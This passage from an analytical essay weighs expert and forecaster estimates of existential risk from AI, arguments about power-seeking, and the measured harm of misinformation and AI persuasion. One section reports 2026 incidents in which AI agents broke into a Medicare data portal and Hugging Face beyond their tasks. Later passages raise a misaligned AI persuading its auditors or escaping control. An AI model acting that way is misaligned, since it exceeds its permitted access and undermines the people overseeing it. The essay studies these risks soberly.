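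Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform people. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 when the question was about every task, but not until 2116 when it was about every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In another study, which Grace and colleagues call an extreme example, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format of the question, and were much lower when the researchers first gave them the odds of some rare events for comparison. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less influenced by how a question is presented, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected by it.

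Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which would matter a great deal if worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues paid participants, said little about the subject in the invitation, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about a tenth of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample was not made up mostly of campaigners. Participants who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. They may have learned something, or they may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried.

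AI has already progressed faster than some of the survey's other forecasts predicted. Participants expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. In November 2026, three years after the survey, AI solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, along with other problems. Such a large mistake about the speed of progress is a reason to doubt the same people's estimates of AI's dangers, but it does not show whether those estimates are too high or too low. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions another round of the survey in 2024, with results "coming soon", but researchers were still using the 2023 answers as their benchmark in late 2026.

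### A forecasting tournament

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. Participants gave probabilities for many threats and tried to change each other's minds.

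Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 3 percent for AI experts (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 10 percent) and 0.38 percent for superforecasters (0.10 to 0.75 percent). The 15 specialists in existential risk said 4.75 percent. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', though the intervals overlap slightly because there were few AI experts. The AI experts' figure is roughly in line with the 2023 survey, which covered a slightly longer period and also counted permanent disempowerment.

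Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months to share their best arguments and incentives to do so. If the two sides had disagreed because one knew facts that the other did not, the discussion should have narrowed the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of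 AI, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and specialists 24.6 percent.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views about long-term risk were all close to zero, so the specialists' short-run record does not show that they are right about extinction.

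Underestimating AI progress could have lowered the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Suppose they had given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2100 and then became certain it would. If nothing else in their reasoning changed, their estimate would double, from 0.38 to 0.76 percent. To reach 3 percent, they would also have to think AGI was more dangerous once built, perhaps because it would arrive before anyone was ready for it.

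Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters with a different outlook. Three-quarters of them put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent, and the group's median predictions for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is good evidence that people can be very worried about AI and still judge its near-term progress soberly. It is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, for the same reason that the superforecasters' mistakes do not settle the question.

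### Who answers, and what they have just heard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave in surveys before and after the event. The question was almost the same as the first one in the AI Impacts survey, but the median answer was 50 percent before the event and 70 percent afterwards.

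People who attend a talk on a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Participants also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out the regulation that might prevent a catastrophe. The 20-point jump in the median also overstates the effect of the talk. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose by about six points, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to change theirs. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

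People who work on existential risk give estimates between those of the AI researchers and the Harvard audience. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a meeting on the subject gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Most people who weren't worried about existential risk would not have been invited.

Prominent individuals differ even more. Grey and Segerie list estimates from below 0.01 percent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). They warn that some of these figures refer to extinction and others to permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. Two of the best-known estimates in between are for outcomes defined even more loosely. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Yoshua Bengio gave a 20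 percent probability "that it turns out catastrophic", while Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A disaster that killed a billion people would fit either description without being an existential catastrophe.

A summary can misstate the results of even a careful survey. In one example, raised in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute reported 23 percent as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the experts' prediction of the share of the panel that would say, in 2030, that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after readers complained.

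The newest answers come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities.

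Agreement among the 241 models is limited evidence, because they learned from much the same books and websites, including the surveys of researchers. About 18 percent of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, along with the effects of alignment training. Adding the models' estimates to the human ones would therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

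### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An engineer can sometimes use a tested theory instead, such as the physics that predicts the load at which a new bridge will fail. AGI has neither, so the estimates rest on forecasters' judgement. People normally trust forecasters who have a record of calibration, meaning that events those forecasters rate at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, but nobody has such a record for extinction.

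Calibration is especially hard to check when probabilities are small. Suppose a hundred separate planets built AGI. If the AI experts in the tournament were right, about three planets would lose everyone, and if the superforecasters were right, most likely none would, or perhaps one. Even with that many cases, chance could make the less accurate group look right. Humanity will go through the transition to AGI only once, and its survival would be consistent with both groups' forecasts.

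The surveys and the tournament mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Survey answers change with wording that should make no difference, the two sides in the tournament did not converge after four months of argument, and accuracy on short-term questions has so far not shown whose long-term estimates deserve more trust. The difference between an estimate of 3 percent and one of 5 percent should therefore not be treated as information about the actual risk.

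The usual reply is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability, because doing nothing is a decision as well. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of losing all eight billion people by a tenth, and the same money could save 100,000 lives elsewhere. If saving as many lives as possible is the aim, the programme is worthwhile when

probability of catastrophe × 0.1 × 8 billion > 100,000,

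which means any probability above one in 8,000. A minister who accepts the rest of the calculation but turns the programme down is acting as if the risk were lower than that. The minister may never have thought of a number, but the decision makes no sense without one.

In this case the disagreement among forecasters hardly matters, since 0.38 percent and 10 percent are both far above one in 8,000. But the calculation also relies on a guess that the programme would reduce the risk by a tenth, and nobody has measured how much any programme would reduce it. If the true reduction were a ten-thousandth, the threshold would be 12.5 percent. The estimates would then matter, and they are not good enough to settle the question. The minister might also refuse to add up small risks to many people, as Curran suggests.

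The reply shows that people cannot avoid assumptions about probability, but not that the published figures are the right ones to use. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Better security for AI systems is an obvious example, because it would also stop ordinary criminals. A long halt to AI research is much harder to defend on this basis, because society would give up a lot whether or not the danger was real.

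In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. This is evidence that the worry is not confined to a few eccentrics, but it does not establish that the chance is actually that high.

### What the two sides disagree about

Some experts may doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI.) He found two clusters of belief, with some people seeing future AI as a tool that its users could always switch off and others expecting it to act as an agent with drives of its own. Only 21 percent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least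 concerned.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since someone who is worried about AI has a reason to read about it. About one respondent in eleven was an AI safety researcher, and most of these came from a single fellowship programme. These researchers were both familiar with the concepts and unusually worried, which could produce part of the correlation even if learning a term changed no one's mind.

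Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed. At Harvard, 60 percent of those who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates after an hour-long talk and discussion. They had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The two studies suggest that a first encounter with the argument can persuade interested newcomers, but that most AI professionals hold opinions too firm for a short passage to change.

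A study in the journal *Risk Analysis* used a more intensive method, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very unlikely and 11 who were much more concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Why They Disagree* reports little convergence between the two groups, which differed mainly in their forecasts and in their ideas about cause and effect, intelligence and control, and less in their moral values.

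*Why They Disagree* reaches a similar result from podcast interviews. It used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk and the premises behind them, and compared those of optimists and pessimists. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do at present. But LeCun expects defences to improve along with attacks, so that a person's own AI assistant would block a manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but it is encouraging that two such different methods both point to disagreements about cause and effect, which evidence could narrow.

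One of the main causal disputes is whether a misaligned AI would seek enough power to disempower everyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters of this claim have not shown it to be true. He grants that power would help an AI system achieve most goals. But he says that money would help him achieve most of his own goals, and he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system can be misaligned trivially, for example by placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The argument works only if systems care so little about humanity that they would accept its permanent disempowerment to achieve their goals.

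In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to establish the point mathematically. They proved, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three positions and stay in whichever has the highest reward. If the four outcomes have different rewards, assigned at random, shutdown is the best outcome only a quarter of the time, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it.

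Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With twelve such states and three positions in the room, the best outcome is in Dreamland 80 percent of the time. If the theorem predicted behaviour, engineers could make a dangerous AI harmless by adding enough of these states. That seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between the twelve states. If so, counting outcomes is also a poor guide to the agent's choices in the original case.

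Thorstad adds that training does not assign goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but a kind person's wish to help is not a matter of luck. This is a strong objection to treating "most reward assignments" as a probability, but it leaves open which goals training does produce, and nobody can settle that by counting. He also argues that the arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, but he does not offer a low probability of his own. Someone could accept everything he says about the theorem and still put the probability of catastrophe at about 5 percent.

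### What the incidents of 2026 show

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about what training produces. He thinks language models understand morality well enough to recognize when an instruction is not meant literally. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also writes that no known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

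The agents of 2026 are not simple. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the breach happened in June but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models.

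Any of the leading models could explain why it is wrong to break into a health service's computers, but these cases show that such an answer is limited evidence of how the same model will behave when it has a task to finish and access to a network. They also show that capable systems now do things outside the laboratory that their developers did not intend, and that the public may learn of it only months later.

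The nineteen cases OpenAI published don't show how often this happens. The rate could be high or tiny, depending on how many tasks its agents carried out, and the number of cases depends on what the company noticed and chose to publish. Poor security may also be partly to blame, as Melanie Mitchell argued about the Hugging Face break-in. A rise in published cases next year could mean that agents had become less trustworthy, that there were more of them, or that companies had become more open.

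These incidents are also very far from a catastrophe. To disempower humanity, AI systems would have to seek far more power than a task required, keep it when people tried to take it back, and succeed against everyone who resisted. A break-in that people discover and stop is at most evidence that a system sought far more power than its task required. The events of 2026 therefore don't refute Thorstad's claim about degree, although they seem to weaken his point about simple systems.

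How much such incidents should change an estimate depends on how surprising they would be if AGI were going to turn out safe. Suppose, for illustration, that they are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who began at 1 percent should then move to about 2 percent, and someone who began at 20 percent should move to about 33 percent, so they would still disagree. The sceptic should move a good deal further if systems were found to seek lasting control over computers or money that their tasks did not require, and to do so more as they became more capable, because that would be much harder to explain in a world where AGI was safe.

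## How much harm misinformation does

Nobody has a reliable total for the harm that misinformation does, though some people have died after believing false stories. Researchers have estimated the damage in a few episodes, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and have run large experiments on how much AI can change people's opinions. Using these results to estimate the yearly harm from AI-made misinformation takes several more steps, most of them guesses.

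### From a false story to a harm

Views are easy to count, but a view does no harm unless it changes what someone believes, and a false belief usually does little harm unless the person acts on it. Suppose ten million people see a false story about a vaccine. If one in a hundred comes to believe it, and one in ten of those skips the vaccine as a result, the story prevents 10,000 vaccinations. If both rates are half as high, it prevents 2,500, and researchers rarely know either rate to within a factor of two.

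Comparing people who saw an anti-vaccine story with people who did not doesn't help much in measuring the story's harm. People who already distrust vaccines are more likely to look for such stories, follow accounts that post them and click on them. They might have refused the vaccine anyway, so attributing every refusal among readers to the story would exaggerate its harm, possibly by a lot.

AI's share of the harm from misinformation has to be separated from the rest. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI reported in October. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under the reporters' names in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Propagandists were inventing reporters long before chatbots existed, so AI's contribution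 is the difference between what these operatives achieved and what they would have achieved without it, and nobody knows how large that difference is. The software that ranks social media posts is also AI, so AI's share also depends on whether one counts ranking posts or only writing them.

### Deaths and costs in the pandemic

*Fault Lines* (2023), a report by an expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies, is one of the few attempts to count deaths from misinformation. The panel commissioned a model of the effects of vaccine hesitancy in Canada between 1 March and 30 November 2021, and of misinformation's part in that hesitancy. The modellers estimated what would have happened if everyone who reported believing COVID-19 was a hoax had accepted a vaccine when they became eligible. Weekly Voice's *'Covid-19 Misinformation' Led To Some 2,800 Deaths* reports that over 2.3 million more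 people would have been vaccinated, and that Canada would have had about 198,000 fewer cases, 13,000 fewer hospitalizations and 2,800 fewer deaths.

Hospital care for those cases cost about C$300 million (US$240 million). The panel called its estimates conservative, and according to Now Toronto, the figure excludes medication outside hospital, doctors' pay and long COVID.

However, the model's central assumption could make its estimate of 2,800 deaths too high. It assumes that misinformation led these people to believe in a hoax, and that this belief led them to avoid the vaccine. Some of them may have already disliked the vaccine or the government and used the hoax story as a justification. Without that story, they might have found another. If half of the 2.3 million would have refused the vaccine anyway, the number of deaths due to misinformation falls to roughly 1,400. The 2,800 deaths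 are therefore best described as associated with a false belief. Better information might have prevented fewer, although the panel also left out people who were put off by milder falsehoods than the hoax story.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, addressed part of this problem with experiments. They showed vaccine stories to a total of 18,725 participants and measured how the stories changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. Because the researchers chose who saw what, prior distrust could not explain the differences. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

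Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most damage per view, but few people saw them. MIT Sloan (2024), where two of the study's three researchers worked, reported that misleading posts without a flag were less persuasive but caused more scepticism about vaccines overall because they reached far more people. Many came from mainstream news outlets. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, cites a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook, over a fifth of Facebook's US users. It had more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined, so it would have done more harm than all of them even if a flagged post were five times as persuasive per view.

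It was true that the doctor had died and that the authorities were investigating. The story misled people by suggesting that the vaccine was probably to blame and by giving no sense of how rare such deaths were. How much harm misinformation does therefore depends heavily on how the word is defined. Most of the damage that Allen and colleagues measured counts only if the definition includes true but misleading stories. Under that broader definition, reputable newspapers caused a good part of the damage, and neither a fact-checker nor a detector of AI-made images would have stopped them.

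In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content, MIT Sloan reported. That is a little over 1 percent of Facebook's American users. The estimate depends on how often people who say they intend to get vaccinated actually do, which the experiments did not observe. The Canadian model implies about one death for every 820 people who went without a vaccine. At that rate, 3 million missed vaccinations would mean about 3,700 deaths. This is a rough estimate, and the true number was probably higher because COVID-19 killed a larger share of Americans than of Canadians.

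Neither estimate is a good guide to a typical year, because in 2021 a deadly virus was spreading and an effective vaccine was available, which made false beliefs about health unusually dangerous. Both studies also leave out other harms, such as riots and the harassment of people accused in rumours. Both cover events before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI wrote little or none of what people read. The studies show that misinformation written by people can kill thousands in a rich country within a year, but other evidence is needed to estimate how much harm AI adds.

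### How far a chatbot can change someone's mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, which involved 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model that was trying to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

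On average, the models shifted people's views by 9.4 points. A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained.

In these experiments, using personal data to tailor arguments to each voter, which many people fear AI will do, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Telling a model to give facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models were most persuasive when they made many claims that could be checked.

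Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the proportion was 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on information and 78 percent when they gave it other instructions. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

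| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

A campaign that wanted only to win arguments could therefore spread about seven times as many false claims per conversation without intending to deceive anyone. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging because it means an honest persuader loses little by staying accurate.

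Effective persuasion doesn't require a powerful model either. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among a small open model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a leading model of 2024. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so safeguards at the large AI companies would not stop a determined propagandist.

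Comparing AI with human persuaders helps to isolate AI's contribution. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them made no significant difference to the debaters' results. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage comes from how much it can say in the time available.

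Participants were also bad at noticing when persuaders misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation has only a small lasting effect, but it may matter if conversations are frequent or come just before a vote.

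All of these effects were measured in paid surveys, where people had agreed to talk about politics. Outside such surveys, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had had one conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments, all pushing the same way, the average opinion among all adults would have moved by about one point at first, with 0.15 points of that shift remaining some months later. Even this estimate is far too high, because most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of the election, and the chatbots are not trying to persuade them.

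### The midterms of November 2026

The 2026 American midterms were a large test of fears about AI and elections, because campaigns used AI far more than ever before. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the final sum was $187 million and that 90 percent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported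 that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI.

These sums measure effort, not harm. Some of the money would otherwise have gone to ordinary attack advertisements, which can also mislead, and a campaign can use AI to illustrate something true.

The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, and the Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. These results make it hard to believe that AI advertisements are irresistible. But nobody knows what the results would have been without the advertisements, so the results don't measure how large their effect was. The fakes might have cost Talarico two points even though he won. Republican strategists told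 Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, so later efforts may work better.

Chatbots could also have misled voters by making mistakes. In tests that Bode and Groome describe, chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately about 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often in Spanish. If 8 percent of American adults, about 21 million people, had each asked one such question, between 1 and 1.7 million would have got a wrong answer. Most would probably have found out in time, from a friend or an official letter, but a few may have lost their vote. People who never use a chatbot can see the same mistakes in search results. In a survey of voters that Xinhua cites, about two in five had seen election details in an AI search summary.

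The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, tested chatbots on false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that the chatbots consistently rejected these claims. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Chatbots will therefore probably give voters sound answers about conspiracy theories, but may not correctly tell them whether a video is real.

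Rumours of election fraud spread widely, mostly without help from AI. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes how thousands of accounts speculated that real power cuts and machine faults at polling stations were deliberate attempts to keep Republicans from voting. The rumours lost much of their force after President Trump told the *New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. When he later cast doubt on the voting machines, his posts excited some activists but did not catch on more widely, and nobody organized disruptive protests. How far an election rumour spreads seems to depend more on what political leaders do with it than on how easily someone can produce it.

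### Whether the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that people were exaggerating how much generative AI would worsen misinformation. AI makes false content easier to produce, but such content was already abundant, and most people see little of it because they do not look for it. Misinformation is limited by low demand and by the difficulty of reaching people who are not already interested. They also argued that propagandists do not need higher-quality fakes, since they can already deceive people with a real photograph and a false caption, and that tailoring a message to its reader does not make it much more persuasive.

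Much of the later evidence fits this argument. Tailoring had only a small effect in the British experiments. On Facebook, exposure mattered far more than persuasiveness, and a newspaper with a large audience did more damage than all the flagged falsehoods. The midterm rumours started from real power cuts. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that prior attitudes and limited attention make lasting changes of opinion harder, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle.

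Unlike fake videos, chatbots don't need to appear in anyone's news feed, because people come to them with questions. If people begin to ask about politics as often as they now ask about recipes, the companies that run the chatbots will have both the audience and the persuasive power. A slight slant in a popular chatbot could then do more harm than a large number of fake videos. There is little sign of this so far, and chatbots could also leave people better informed, as they seem to when someone asks about voting machines.

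The other reply is that these studies measure the wrong thing. They test whether a particular message changed a particular opinion, but the worst effect of misinformation may be that people gradually stop trusting any source, including accurate ones. Once people know that videos can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. According to research that Bode and Groome describe, election officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset and worry that AI-generated content will undermine it. The Canadian panel thought that misinformation also damages people's ability to act together, a harm that hospital costs do not include.

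If misinformation makes a whole society less trusting, an experiment would have trouble detecting the effect. The control group lives in the same society as everyone else, so both groups would be equally suspicious and the comparison would show no difference. Researchers could compare countries or follow one country over time, but trust also falls because of corruption, recessions and wars, and it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to misinformation. Alarm about misinformation could also reduce trust, by making people think that everything they read may be false.

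The studies can therefore show that the immediate effects of AI-made misinformation have been modest, but not how large the slow effects are. The studies would miss slow effects, which makes their size uncertain but isn't evidence that they are large. A slow loss of trust is also how misinformation might contribute to something much worse, so it is uncertain whether the harm is bounded.

### How misinformation could contribute to a collapse

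Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, a superintelligence causes it in one abrupt event. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

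In one version, a superintelligence could reach every important system from a single starting point. In the accumulative version, separate AI systems cause problems in particular areas, such as labour markets or the news, and these problems make each other worse. No single system needs to be misaligned or even very intelligent.

She illustrates this with an imaginary scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

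Misinformation does not cause the blackout in this story. It makes the blackout harder to recover from, in several steps:

1. False and fabricated material becomes so common that people can no longer tell which sources are reliable.
2. They stop believing official sources, or believe only those on their own side.
3. An emergency occurs that people can contain only if most of them accept the same facts and follow the same instructions.
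4. Too few do, so the emergency lasts longer and spreads to other systems.
5. The damage goes so far that society cannot rebuild.

The pandemic offers some evidence for the middle of this chain. In the Canadian model, 2.3 million people, about 6 percent of the country, believed the disease was a hoax and went unvaccinated. If the virus were much deadlier, the same refusal could lead to far more deaths. But some of those people would surely have changed their minds if they had seen a tenth of their neighbours die, so the refusal rate from a mild pandemic may not apply to a severe one.

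The last step has much less support. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect failures to spread, but not to expect them to be permanent. The world recovered from COVID-19, and the same connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines and the knowledge of how to make them. A collapse that killed hundreds of millions of people and took a century to repair would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

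Some people also object that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and suggests computer simulations to test the idea. Her argument establishes a possible route to an accumulative catastrophe, but she doesn't give a probability for it or say how much disruption a society can absorb before it reaches the point of no return.

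Misinformation could also make the decisive kind of catastrophe more likely. Governments might have to act on a warning that an AI system was escaping control, but a public that had seen many fake warnings might not believe it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the concern that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. In that case the two harms being compared would overlap, and adding them together could count the same catastrophe twice.

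### Direct harm plus an added chance of catastrophe

The total expected harm from misinformation has two parts. One is the direct harm, *D*, such as the deaths of people who refused a vaccine. The other is the amount by which misinformation raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, Δ*p*, multiplied by the size of that catastrophe, *L*:

total expected harm = *D* + Δ*p* × *L*.

Both parts have to cover the same period. If *L* is the death of all eight billion people now alive, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe adds

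0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths.

If people worldwide had died because of the hoax story at Canada's 2021 rate, the toll would have been about 590,000. This is a crude figure for *D*, since many countries had few vaccines to refuse and many had younger populations. But it suggests that the second part of the sum would exceed the direct deaths of a bad pandemic year if misinformation raised the chance of catastrophe by only one in 14,000. Leaving the second part out assumes that the true increase is smaller than that.

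Nobody knows whether it is. One could estimate Δ*p* by multiplying three numbers, much as Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises about AGI. The table shows the result when each number is three times lower or higher than a middle guess. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance this century of an emergency that could destroy civilization if people handled it badly | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
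| Rise in the chance of handling it badly, because of misinformation | 1.7 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| Chance that handling it badly leads to an irreversible collapse | 0.67% | 2% | 6% |
| Δ*p* | 0.0004 points | 0.01 points | 0.27 points |
| Expected deaths if the collapse killed everyone | 30,000 | 800,000 | 22 million |

The highest total is more than 700 times the lowest, although every guess is within a factor of three of the middle one. Evidence does little to narrow this range. The pandemic gives a rough idea of how many people refuse to cooperate when they believe a falsehood, but it was not an emergency that threatened civilization. There is no evidence for the third number from a modern global society, because none has collapsed.

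Several of the assumptions also exaggerate the total. An irreversible collapse might leave many survivors and so kill fewer than eight billion people, though the loss to future generations could still be vast. And Δ*p* in the table covers all misinformation, most of which people would produce without AI. If AI is responsible for a tenth of the effect, the middle figure falls to 80,000.

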